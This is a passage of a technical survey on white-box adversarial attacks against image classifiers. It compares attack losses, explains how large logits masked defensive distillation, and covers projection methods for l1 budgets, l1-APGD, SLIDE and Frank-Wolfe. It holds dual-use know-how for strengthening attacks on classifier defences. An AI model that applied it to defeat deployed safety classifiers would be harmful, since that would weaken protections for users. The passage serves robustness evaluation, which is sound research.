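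## The objective: which loss stands in for misclassification

What an attacker wants to maximise is the error count, which is 1 when the label is wrong and 0 when it is right. With $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $y$ for the true label, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, write it as

$$\text{error} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_y \le \max_{i\ne y} z_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

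The count is flat everywhere except at the decision boundary, where it jumps. For an image that the classifier gets right with some room to spare, a slight change to any pixel leaves the count at 0, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction to move in. Gradient attacks therefore climb a surrogate loss instead. At a fixed budget, any difference between two surrogates is a difference in how well the attack searches. (Comparing networks by a surrogate is a separate risk: Le and colleagues prove that it can reverse their ranking by robust accuracy.)

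### Three losses and their gradients

Cross-entropy is the usual training loss. If $p_i$ is the probability that the softmax function gives to class $i$, the loss and its gradient with respect to the image are

$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad (p_y-1)\nabla z_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\nabla z_i .$$

A step along this gradient lowers the true class and raises every rival in proportion to its current probability.

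The logit margin involves only the true class and the strongest rival $r$:

$$z_r - z_y, \qquad \nabla z_r - \nabla z_y .$$

It is positive exactly when a rival is ahead, so its sign matches the error count.

The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, divides the margin by the gap between the highest logit and the third-highest. For a correctly classified image whose third-highest logit is $z_s$, this gives

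$$\frac{z_r - z_y}{z_y - z_s}, \qquad \frac{\nabla z_r}{z_y-z_s} - \frac{(z_r-z_s)\nabla z_y + (z_y-z_r)\nabla z_s}{(z_y-z_s)^2}.$$

The value lies between −1 and 0 until the label changes. Since DLR needs a third logit, it doesn't exist for a two-class problem.

Suppose three classes have logits 2, 0 and −2, and the first is correct. The coefficients on the three logit gradients are:

| Loss | True class | Strongest rival | Third class |
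|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.133 | +0.117 | +0.016 |
| Margin | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.125 | +0.25 | −0.125 |

The losses disagree about the third class. Cross-entropy raises it slightly, the margin ignores it, and DLR pushes it down.

### When large logits erase the gradient

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number never changes the predicted label, but it can destroy the cross-entropy gradient. This is easiest to see with two classes. The rival's probability is then $1-p_y$, and the gradient becomes

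$$(1-p_y)\,(\nabla z_r - \nabla z_y).$$

With logits 2 and 0, the factor $1-p_y$ is $1/(1+e^2)$, or about 0.12. With logits 200 and 0, it is about $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number in single precision, the usual format for neural networks, is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores a zero. The sign of zero is zero, so a PGD step doesn't change the image. The margin gradient becomes a hundred times larger and keeps the same signs. In the three-class example, multiplying the logits by 100 changes neither DLR, which stays at −0.5, nor its gradient with respect to the pixels.

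The same formula shows that with two classes, cross-entropy and margin loss have the same effect on a sign-based attack until the factor rounds to zero, because multiplying by a positive factor doesn't change a sign. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) confirms this on non-image data. PGD cut one classifier's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights the classes equally, to 0.033 and another's to 0.401 with either loss.

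Defensive distillation, an early defence, owed its apparent success to this rounding. It trained a network with the logits divided by a temperature $T$ and removed the division at test time, so the network learned to produce logits about $T$ times larger. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 482 on average at $T=100$, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. In the original evaluation on MNIST, the attack's success rate had fallen from 91% at $T=1$ to 24% at $T=5$ and 0.5% at $T=100$. Carlini and Wagner found that the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues worked again once they replaced cross-entropy with a margin on the logits, and that dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax should also fix the attack. Their own $\ell_2$ attack succeeded on every image, although the average perturbation on MNIST rose from 1.76 to 2.2. The fast gradient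 sign method still failed after the same division, and they could not explain why.

Later defences had the same problem, apparently by accident. In 2020 Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network that classified 81.3% of clean images correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left its robust accuracy at 79.7%, while targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss lowered it to 41.2%. Almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and simply dividing the logits by a constant made PGD's result much more accurate.

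*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) describes an attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 255/255, which allows the attacker to replace the input with any valid image. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy did not bring one network's robust accuracy to zero, even after extensive tuning. An attacker with that budget could submit a picture of another class, so the failure was entirely in the optimisation. The researchers switched to a loss they call modified DLR, which has no denominator and is therefore the logit margin.

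Cross-entropy has one clear use, against defences that add randomness to the network. With these defences, an image that barely crosses the boundary may cross back on the next run. Maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the network's confidence in the true class after the label has changed. In all nine of Croce and Hein's tests on such networks, Auto-PGD was stronger with cross-entropy than with DLR, by 0.6 to 5.4 points.

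### Seven objectives for the penalty attack

Carlini and Wagner chose the margin for their penalty attack after comparing seven objectives in 2016. Each objective had to be zero or less exactly when the network classified the image as the target class $t$. They attacked 1,000 MNIST instances, using the same optimiser and search over the penalty weight $c$ for every objective. In the table, $[u]_+$ is the larger of $u$ and zero, and softplus is $\log(1+e^u)$, a smooth version of $[u]_+$. The table's results use their tanh encoding of the pixel limits.

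| Objective | Success, random target | Mean $\ell_2$ size, random target | Success, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$: cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 | 100% |
| $f_2$: $[\max_{i\ne t}p_i - p_t]_+$ | 44% | 3.22 | 18% |
| $f_3$: softplus of the same difference | 44% | 3.47 | 17% |
| $f_4$: $[0.5-p_t]_+$ | 55% | 4.03 | 24% |
| $f_5$: a logarithm of $p_t$ | 100% | 3.58 | 100% |
| $f_6$: $[\max_{i\ne t}z_i - z_t]_+$ | 100% | 3.47 | 100% |
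| $f_7$: softplus of the same difference | 100% | 3.53 | 100% |

(The formula printed for $f_5$ takes the logarithm of a number that can never be positive, so it must contain a misprint.)

The sizes are averages over successful attacks only, so the 3.22 for $f_2$ leaves out the 56% of cases where the attack failed and is not evidence that $f_2$ is a strong objective. Among the four objectives that always succeeded, cross-entropy needed perturbations about 25% larger than the capped logit margin $f_6$. The order was the same on CIFAR-10.

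Carlini and Wagner attribute the differences to the balance between the two terms of the penalty problem. A fixed weight $c$ works well only if the loss gradient stays roughly the same size throughout the search. But as the image moves toward an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-curve that is nearly flat at the start. They measured an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. The weight $c$ must therefore be very large to start the search moving, and for $f_4$ it averaged about a million. Once the image has left the flat region, that weight is far too large, and the distance term has almost no effect on the search.

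This account fits the three objectives that use bare probabilities, which are the ones that often failed. Carlini and Wagner also apply it to cross-entropy, where it is less convincing. The gradient of $-\log p_t$ multiplies $\nabla z_t$ by $-(1-p_t)$, and $1-p_t$ is close to 1 when the target is still unlikely. The logarithm removes the flat part of the curve, so the extra 25% needs another explanation.

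### How maximising cross-entropy can miss an error

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that, with three or more classes, the allowed image with the highest cross-entropy may be one the network classifies correctly, even when it misclassifies another allowed image. Unlike vanishing gradients, which are a numerical problem, this flaw would remain with exact arithmetic and a perfect optimiser.

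An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can pick a correctly classified image over a misclassified one, and so report a failure. For example, a network with ten classes might give the true class of one candidate image a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the others 0.10 each. It classifies this image correctly, yet the cross-entropy is 2.21. On a second candidate, it might give the true class 0.49 and one rival 0.51. This image is misclassified, but its cross-entropy is only 0.71.

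Cross-entropy alone doesn't determine whether the predicted label is right when the loss is between $\log 2$, or 0.69, and $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. If the label is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least $\log 2$. If the loss exceeds $\log K$, the true class has a probability below $1/K$, so some other class must have a higher probability and the label is wrong. This range is empty with two classes, runs from 0.69 to 2.30 with ten, and extends to 6.91 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

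Robey and colleagues also construct a case where gradient ascent on cross-entropy leads to a point that the network still classifies correctly. An image has two pixels (without the usual limits on their values), and the network computes three logits, $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. At the point $(0,-1)$ they are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.8. The first column below shows the result of maximising cross-entropy, and the second shows the result of maximising the margin of class 3 over class 1.

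| | Highest cross-entropy | Highest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | (0, 0.8) | (0.57, 0.57) |
| Logits | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Label | correct | wrong |

Cross-entropy increases as the gaps between the true class and both rival classes narrow, and an attacker can best narrow both by lowering the true class's score. But the image is misclassified only if the attacker uses part of the perturbation budget to raise one rival's score while lowering the other's.

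Their remedy is to maximise the margin $z_j - z_y$ separately for each rival class $j$ and keep the best result. If the highest maximum is positive, the image that attains it is an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists within the budget. This reformulation is exact for any network, but guaranteeing that no adversarial example exists requires the true maximum of each margin, which gradient ascent on a deep network may not reach. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass for every rival, so the method takes $K-1$ times as much computation as a single search, which is nine times as much on CIFAR-10 and 999 times as much on ImageNet.

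Robey and colleagues called the attack BETA and tested it in 2023 on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, with 30 steps per class. The networks' robust accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 points higher under BETA than under AutoAttack, but BETA ran about five times faster. Auto-PGD with targeted DLR and 30 steps was as strong as BETA on one network and stronger on the other eight, by at most 0.13 points. The strength of both attacks evidently comes more from searching class by class than from the exact form of the margin.

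### One search or one per class

At each step, an untargeted margin attack pushes toward whichever rival class currently scores highest. That class may be unable to overtake the true class within the perturbation budget, even when a class that starts with a lower score could. A targeted attack pursues the same class throughout. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026), which studies attackers without access to gradients, treats the margin loss's focus on one rival as a form of implicit targeting. To measure what fixing a target early adds, it replaces the margin loss in one attack with cross-entropy.

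For targeted searches, Croce and Hein had to change DLR's denominator. If the target has the third-highest logit, the numerator and denominator of the original ratio are equal in size, and the loss is stuck at −1. The new denominator is the highest logit minus the average of the third- and fourth-highest, so the targeted loss needs at least four classes.

In their 2020 comparison, Croce and Hein gave the untargeted attack five restarts and the targeted attack one run for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The targeted attack was stronger on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On most CIFAR-10 networks it lowered accuracy by a further one to four points, but on one it lowered it by a further 12.5, from 48.4% to 35.9%. Some of this gain comes from extra computation, since nine runs of 100 steps use 80% more steps than five. Extra steps can't explain all of it,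 because the untargeted attack was stronger on six of nine MNIST networks despite using fewer. Croce and Hein included the targeted version in AutoAttack and kept the limit of nine classes for every dataset, so it takes the same number of steps on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10.

### Losses at equal cost

Croce and Hein (2020) ran Auto-PGD with three losses on 43 networks trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Average robust accuracy was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points weaker than DLR and never more than 5 points stronger. The three losses hardly differed on networks trained to resist $\ell_2$ attacks.

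Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, repeated the comparison on 29 newer robust networks and added a fourth loss, the probability margin $p_r - p_y$. Its gradient is

$$p_y\,\nabla(-\log p_y) + p_r\,\nabla\log p_r .$$

The first term lowers the true class's score, as cross-entropy does, and the second raises the strongest rival's. Without the weights $p_y$ and $p_r$, the two gradients would sum to the gradient of the ordinary logit margin. With the weights, the attack behaves like cross-entropy while the rival is unlikely, and increasingly targets the rival as its probability approaches that of the true class.

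These are average robust accuracies, in per cent, after 100 steps of Auto-PGD, with AutoAttack's 4,900 steps for reference:

| Dataset | Networks | Cross-entropy | DLR | Margin | Probability margin | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.4 | 68.5 | 68.4 | 68.2 | 67.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 41.1 | 38.3 | 38.2 | 37.6 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 56.4 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 54.2 | 53.5 |

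The probability margin was the strongest of the four losses on every network. Cross-entropy was clearly the weakest on the two CIFAR datasets, but on ImageNet it beat the logit margin on six of the eleven networks.

The probability margin performs best here, even though $f_2$, which is nearly the same quantity, failed more than half the time in 2016. The two results come from different formulations. Carlini and Wagner had to balance the loss against a distance term, so a tiny gradient made the attack fail. In a fixed-budget attack with sign steps, the size of the gradient doesn't matter unless it rounds to zero.

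Xie and colleagues built a two-stage attack from this loss. In their preferred setting, a single run, the first 25 steps maximise $-p_y$, which has the same gradient signs as cross-entropy, and the other 75 maximise the probability margin. Average robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 networks was 67.5%, within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's. The attack also uses a different step-size schedule, so this result can't be attributed to the loss alone.

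*MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of many losses at once. It ran Auto-PGD for 50 steps with each of eight losses: cross-entropy, the margin, DLR, a boosted cross-entropy and four formulas that earlier researchers had found by automated search. Averaged over 12 CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy was 64.2% after one run with cross-entropy and 64.0% after five. Together, one run with each of the eight losses lowered it to 61.5%, so varying the loss helped the attack much more than repeating cross-entropy did.

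Most of that gain is available from a single run. Guo and colleagues combined the eight losses into one smooth objective that is high only if all eight are, and optimised one perturbation for it. Average robust accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 61.2% after 40 separate runs, five per loss. Using eight losses here takes barely more computation than using one, because they share the computationally intensive passes through the network and only the short calculation on the logits is repeated.

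The choice of losses in the mixture still mattered. On one large CIFAR-10 network, a single run combining cross-entropy, the margin and DLR left 68.8% robust accuracy, no better than cross-entropy alone. A combination of three of the searched formulas left 66.5%. Two of the searched formulas don't use the true label and instead reward a smaller lead for whichever class is ahead. This works as an attack because the leading class is the true one while the network still classifies the image correctly. On eight of the 17 networks in the study, one of those two formulas was the strongest single loss.

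About 61% of the key adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and 58% on ImageNet scored high on all eight losses. For those images, an attack that scores high on one loss generally scores high on the others, and the differences in robust accuracy come from the remaining images.

When the attacker targets each class separately, the choice of loss has little effect. Xie and colleagues followed their two-stage attack with nine targeted runs of Auto-PGD, using DLR, the margin or the probability margin as the loss. On each of the ten CIFAR-10 networks, the three final robust accuracies were within 0.06 points. They agree partly because all three versions began with the same two-stage attack, which had already found most of the errors. The 900 extra steps of the targeted runs lowered robust accuracy by about 0.5 points on one network and by less than 0.25 on the other nine.

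## Keeping the attacked image within its limits: projection, clipping and substitution

With any loss, a gradient step can push a pixel below 0 or above 1, or change the image by more than the budget allows. The attacker must either bring the image back into the allowed set after each step or formulate the problem so that the image can't leave it. This is easy under $\ell_\infty$, but under $\ell_1$ the budget and the pixel range interact, so enforcing them one after the other weakens the attack.

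### Three treatments of the pixel range

In 2016 Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of keeping the attacked image within its limits in their penalty attack. Let $J$ be the penalised objective, $f$ its loss term and $x'=x+\delta$ the attacked image.

Projection takes an ordinary step of size $\eta$ and then clips every pixel:

$$x' \leftarrow \min\big(\max(x'-\eta\nabla J(x'),\,0),\,1\big).$$

Clipping after each step can go wrong when the optimiser uses momentum, a running average of past steps. If a pixel is at its upper limit of 1 and the gradient keeps pushing it up, the average keeps growing, so the pixel stays at 1 for a while after the gradient reverses.

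The second treatment leaves $\delta$ free and clips inside the loss, which becomes

$$f\big(\min(\max(x+\delta,\,0),\,1)\big).$$

With clipping, a pixel of 0.9 that is raised by 0.3 counts as 1, as it would after any increase above 0.1. The loss is therefore flat around that value, so the gradient for that pixel is zero even if a lower value would be better.

The third treatment changes the search variable. The attacker optimises an unrestricted number $w_i$ for each pixel and sets

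$$x'_i = \tfrac12\big(\tanh(w_i)+1\big),$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. The slope of $x'_i$ with respect to $w_i$ is $2x'_i(1-x'_i)$. It is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and about 0.02 for a pixel of 0.01, so pixels near the limits move slowly but never quite stop. A fully black pixel would need an infinite $w_i$, and Carlini and Wagner scale by slightly more than 1/2 to avoid the resulting division by zero. Apart from such end points, the substitution can produce every valid image, so it is an equivalent reformulation.

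With the capped logit margin as the loss, all three treatments succeeded on every MNIST image. The average $\ell_2$ sizes were:

| Treatment | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clipping inside the loss | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| Tanh substitution | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |

The underlying problem is the same in each row, so the differences come from how well the optimiser solved it. Projection did as well as the substitution, even though the optimiser, Adam, uses momentum. Clipping inside the loss needed changes about a fifth larger for random targets. Carlini and Wagner still built their final $\ell_2$ attack on the substitution.

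The choice among the three methods matters more when the loss function is poor. With a capped difference of probabilities as the loss, the success rate on random targets was 44% with substitution, 63% with clipping inside the loss and 74% with projection. However, the extra successes involved large perturbations. With projection, the average size was 15.06, more than half the distance between an all-black and an all-white MNIST image.

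An ordinary image file stores only 256 brightness levels, and none of the three methods accounts for this. Carlini and Wagner solve the problem with continuous pixel values and then round the result. If rounding spoils the attack, they repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. This search never failed in their tests. Rounding rarely matters for a fast gradient sign attack with a budget of 0.1, but it can matter for their $\ell_\infty$ attack on ImageNet, which needed an average change of only about 0.004, or roughly one brightness level.

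### Projecting onto two limits at once

An $\ell_\infty$ budget limits each pixel to an interval, as does the valid pixel range. The overlap of two intervals is another interval, so clipping to one and then the other gives the exact projection. With an $\ell_1$ budget, projecting onto the budget and then clipping to the pixel range is generally not exact, because the pixels share the budget and any part that one pixel can't use is available to the others.

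To project a proposed perturbation $v$ onto the $\ell_1$ ball alone, subtract the same amount $\lambda$ from the magnitude of every entry, stopping at zero, with $\lambda$ just large enough for the total to meet the budget. If entry $i$ must also stay between a lowest change $a_i$ and a highest change $b_i$, the nearest allowed perturbation is

$$z_i = \operatorname{clip}\big(\operatorname{sign}(v_i)\max(|v_i|-\lambda,\,0),\ a_i,\ b_i\big).$$

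The formula resembles projection followed by clipping, except that $\lambda$ is chosen so that the total meets the budget after clipping. If clipping alone brings the total within the budget, $\lambda$ is zero.

Suppose the proposed change is $(0.6, 0.3, -0.1)$, the $\ell_1$ budget is 0.5, no entry may change by more than 0.3, and the pixel range imposes no further limit. Enforcing the budget and the cap together takes $\lambda=0.1$, which reduces the magnitudes to 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The cap then lowers the first to 0.3, and the result, $(0.3, 0.2, 0)$, uses the whole budget. Projecting onto the $\ell_1$ ball first takes $\lambda=0.2$ and gives $(0.4, 0.1, 0)$. Capping that afterwards gives $(0.3, 0.1, 0)$, which leaves unused 0.1 of the budget that could have gone to the second entry.

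| Procedure | Result | Budget used | $\ell_2$ distance from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint projection | (0.3, 0.2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| $\ell_1$ projection, then cap | (0.3, 0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| Cap, then $\ell_1$ projection | (0.23, 0.23, −0.03) | 0.5 | 0.38 |

Reversing the order uses the whole budget but gives a result even farther from the proposal. A limit on pixel values has the same effect as the cap. If the first pixel starts at 0.7 and can't exceed 1, it can rise by only 0.3, so the first two rows stay the same even without the cap.

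### What the correct $\ell_1$ set is worth

*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that sorting the entries is enough to find $\lambda$ for the intersection of the $\ell_1$ ball and the pixel range. The computation grows as $d\log d$ for $d$ entries, the same rate as for the ball alone. Earlier $\ell_1$ versions of PGD, including SLIDE (2019), projected onto the ball and then clipped. The clipped result never uses more of the budget than the exact projection, and often uses less. In simulations where a step moved fewer than about 50 entries, the clipped point was deep inside the ball, while the exact projection stayed on its surface. SLIDE moves 31 entries at a time on CIFAR-10, so it hardly explores large parts of the allowed set.

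The pixel range also changes which step is best, as it did for the four-pixel classifier. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 12, the attacker can't apply the whole change to the entry with the largest gradient, because no entry can change by more than 1. The best valid step moves entries to their pixel limits one after another, largest gradient first, until the total change reaches 12. In a random image, an entry can move by half the brightness range on average before it reaches its limit, so this step changes about 25 entries.

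Moving 25 of 3,072 entries at a time would be slow in a run of 100 iterations, so Croce and Hein's attack, $\ell_1$-APGD, starts by moving a fifth of the entries. After every 4% of the run, it resets that number to two-thirds of the number of entries changed in the best perturbation so far. The step size starts at the full budget and shrinks while the number of moving entries is stable. To find a good starting point, the attack first solves a relaxed problem, running the first 30% of its iterations with three times the real budget and the next 30% with twice the budget. It then projects the result onto the real allowed set and continues from there.

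In 2021, Croce and Hein ran several attacks for 100 iterations on 12 CIFAR-10 networks. $\ell_1$-APGD was the strongest attack on 11 of them. Average robust accuracy on those 11 was 32.9% under $\ell_1$-APGD and 38.5% under SLIDE, and the difference ranged from 1.4 to 11.7 points. On the other network, whose defence obscured the gradients, SLIDE lowered robust accuracy to 33.3%, compared with 41.4% for $\ell_1$-APGD, and an attack that uses no gradients lowered it to 20.2%. On a small network, $\ell_1$-APGD took 27 seconds for 1,000 images and SLIDE took about 25.

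Projecting onto the correct set explains only part of that gain. Switching SLIDE to the exact projection improved it only slightly, while switching $\ell_1$-APGD to the approximate one weakened it by much more. Even choosing the best of five sparsity levels separately for each network lowers SLIDE's average only to 37.9%. Most of the improvement seems to require both the adaptive schedule and the exact projection.

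Some published robustness figures turned out to be far too high. The reported $\ell_1$ robust accuracies of three networks trained against several norms were between 53% and 55%. An ensemble built around the new attack lowered them to between 46.5% and 51.9%, and lowered another network's reported accuracy from 59.6% to 7.6%. Croce and Hein also trained a network on SLIDE's examples. After about 4,000 training iterations, it still resisted SLIDE, but its robust accuracy under $\ell_1$-APGD had fallen almost to zero. They suspect that examples of one fixed sparsity leave much of the allowed set unexplored during training.

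### Capping the change to each entry

An $\ell_1$ budget of 4 lets an attacker turn four black entries fully white or change hundreds of entries by barely visible amounts. Attacks tend to concentrate the budget on a few large changes. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (October 2026) measured how much of the attacks' success remains when a cap rules out large changes to single entries. They ran $\ell_1$-APGD, SLIDE and the smallest-change attack FMN on six ordinarily trained networks, for a total of 18 settings. They kept each attack's objective and update rule and changed only the projection, using the joint one worked through above. The $\ell_1$ budget was 4 on the CIFAR datasets and 20 on ImageNet.

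For each setting, Shirian and colleagues looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success. In brightness levels out of 255, the caps were:

| Network | $\ell_1$-APGD | SLIDE | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 8 | 32 | 8 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4 | 8 | 8 |
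| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 4 | 8 | 16 |

At these caps the attacks retained a median of 97% of their success. The selection rule guarantees at least 95%, so it is more informative that no setting needed a cap above 32/255. The median largest change fell by 80%, and the effective number of changed entries, $\lVert\delta\rVert_1^2/\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$, which equals $n$ when $n$ entries change by the same amount, nearly tripled. A CIFAR image has plenty of room for this spreading, since even at a cap of 2/255 an attacker can use a whole budget of 4 by changing 510 of its 3,072 entries.

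The cap spreads the perturbation over more entries, even when the total change is the same. Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on each image with exactly the total change that the capped attack had used. For $\ell_1$-APGD on the ImageNet ResNet-50, the median largest change was 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it, while the effective number of entries was 215 without the cap and 1,770 with it. The uncapped attack still succeeded on 97% of those images. Most of these images therefore have both concentrated and spread-out adversarial examples at the same $\ell_1$ size, and the usual attacks find the concentrated ones.

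A cap sometimes made an attack more successful, even though it can only shrink the allowed set. On the vision transformer, $\ell_1$-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap, 78.8% with a cap of 32/255 and 67.3% with 4/255. Every example found under the cap is also valid without it, so the uncapped attack missed at least 15 points of possible success. The table therefore overstates how much success the attack keeps at 4/255, which is 106% of the uncapped result but only 85% of the best result found. More computation narrows such gaps. On 700 ImageNet images and the ResNet-50, the attack capped at 64/255 led the uncapped one by 4 points after one run and by 2 after five. Part of the success kept under a cap may therefore come from better optimisation in the capped set. For SLIDE, the baseline also uses the attack's original projection, so the comparison changes both the cap and the accuracy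 of the projection.

The cap has to be applied during the search. Shirian and colleagues also ran attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 without a cap and clipped the finished result to 16/255. The success rate of $\ell_1$-APGD was 46.7%, 45 points lower than with joint projection at every step, and FMN's was 3.8%, 88 points lower. FMN's drop is probably larger because it searches for the smallest change and stops right at the decision boundary, so removing almost any part of the perturbation undoes the misclassification. $\ell_1$-APGD keeps raising the loss, so it can lose some of its perturbation and still succeed. These drops are much larger than the waste in the three-entry example would suggest, because an attack that clips at every step can make up for the waste in later steps, while a finished perturbation can't.

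Results on adversarially trained networks were more varied. On the network that Croce and Hein had trained against $\ell_1$ attacks, $\ell_1$-APGD needed a cap of 32/255 and SLIDE needed 64/255. Both needed 64/255 on a network trained against three norms at once. On two transformers trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, $\ell_1$-APGD fell below 95% retention at every cap tested, up to 64/255. This is plausible because those networks were trained to resist small changes spread over the whole image, and a cap limits the attacker to such changes.

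SLIDE is an apparent exception to this, since it kept all its success at 4/255 on the ImageNet transformer. That result tells us little about the network, because SLIDE had fooled it on only 6% of images to begin with, compared with 21% for $\ell_1$-APGD.

### Replacing projection with a linear problem

The Frank–Wolfe method, also called the conditional gradient method, never leaves the allowed set and so needs no projection. At each step it pretends that the loss is linear and finds the perturbation $v$ in the allowed set that would raise the loss most. It then moves part of the way there:

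$$\delta_{t+1} = (1-\gamma_t)\,\delta_t + \gamma_t v_t,\qquad 0<\gamma_t\le 1.$$

The new point is a weighted average of two allowed points, so it is allowed too if the set is convex. For norm balls, the linear problem has a closed-form solution. With $g$ for the gradient of the loss:

| Norm | Best perturbation $v$ for a linear loss |
|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$ |
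| $\ell_2$ | $\epsilon\,g/\lVert g\rVert_2$ |
| $\ell_1$ | $\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_j)$ in the entry $j$ with the largest gradient, zero elsewhere |

In $\ell_\infty$, a single Frank-Wolfe step with $\gamma=1$ is the fast gradient sign method. In $\ell_1$, each step adds at most one new entry to the perturbation, so ten steps can change at most ten entries. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) solves the linear problem over the norm ball only, and still clips the pixels after each step. Croce and Hein's rule of filling entries to their pixel limits in order of gradient size solves the linear problem over the part of the $\ell_1$ ball that lies within the pixel range, and would make the clipping unnecessary.

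Chen and colleagues wanted smaller perturbations as well as success. PGD quickly reaches the edge of the budget, while Frank–Wolfe with small steps tends to stay inside, a motive that the survey *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) also gives. If the gradient signs stay the same, the $\ell_\infty$ size after $t$ steps of constant $\gamma$ is $\epsilon(1-(1-\gamma)^t)$. With $\gamma=0.1$, five steps use 41% of the budget. In 2018 Chen and colleagues ran targeted $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with these results:

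| Attack | MNIST, $\epsilon=0.3$: iterations | MNIST: size | ImageNet, $\epsilon=0.05$: iterations | ImageNet: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 | 0.277 | 8.7 | 0.049 |
| PGD-like attack with momentum | 4.0 | 0.279 | 5.0 | 0.049 |
| Frank–Wolfe with momentum | 3.3 | 0.256 | 4.8 | 0.019 |

All three attacks succeeded on every image, so the budget was too large for the experiment to show which one finds more adversarial examples. Much of the reduction in iterations relative to plain PGD comes from momentum, as the middle row shows. The smaller perturbations on ImageNet are a real difference, but none of these attacks minimises perturbation size, so the natural comparison on that measure would be an attack that does.

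*Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, December 2025) was meant to compare Frank–Wolfe with PGD across norms and models. It gives the linear steps for all three norms, but reports accuracy under the two methods only for $\ell_1$. The table shows the percentage accuracy after the attack at the largest budget for each network.

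| Network | $\ell_1$ budget | Steps | No attack | PGD | Frank–Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 0.5 | 3 | 92.68 | 92.63 | 87.21 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 64/255 | 10 | 94.37 | 94.19 | 92.08 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 64/255 | 5 | 97.28 | 97.28 | 97.21 |

Frank–Wolfe is the stronger attack on every network, though neither attack achieves much on the transformer. (Korotkova and Katrutsa also list a ten-step Frank–Wolfe result of 92.08% for the transformer, but that row exactly repeats the ResNet-56 accuracies at all four budgets, so it is almost certainly a copying error.) The budgets are tiny, since 64/255 is the total change allowed over all entries, about 1/48 of the budget of 12 that Croce and Hein used. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 64/255 would allow a total change of 771 on a CIFAR-10 image, which is why the fast gradient sign method, included for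 reference with $\ell_\infty$ limits, cut the ResNet-56's accuracy to 20.9%.

Projection probably had little to do with PGD's poor performance. On the ResNet-56, PGD changed about 2,957 of the 3,072 entries, so the average change per entry was below 0.0001. Frank–Wolfe changed 2.8 entries on average. Steps along the sign of the gradient would explain PGD's small, widespread changes, because they change every entry by the same amount and the $\ell_1$ projection then shrinks all the changes equally. SLIDE or $\ell_1$-APGD would have been a fairer comparison, because they also project but take sparse steps.

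The same caution applies to the running times. One step on the ResNet-56 took 1.3 milliseconds per image with Frank–Wolfe and 162 with PGD. But the fast gradient sign method, which involves no $\ell_1$ projection, took 154, so the projection can't explain the gap. On the transformer, where running the network takes most of the time, five steps took 1.94 seconds with Frank–Wolfe and 2.09 with PGD.

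Korotkova and Katrutsa expected refined versions of the method to do better. One adds momentum, and another, called away-steps, can also reduce the weight of an earlier choice of $v$ that turned out badly. After ten steps on the ResNet-56, the momentum version left an accuracy of 92.13% and away-steps left 92.10%, no better than the plain method's 92.08%.

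## Exact and relaxed encodings of the network

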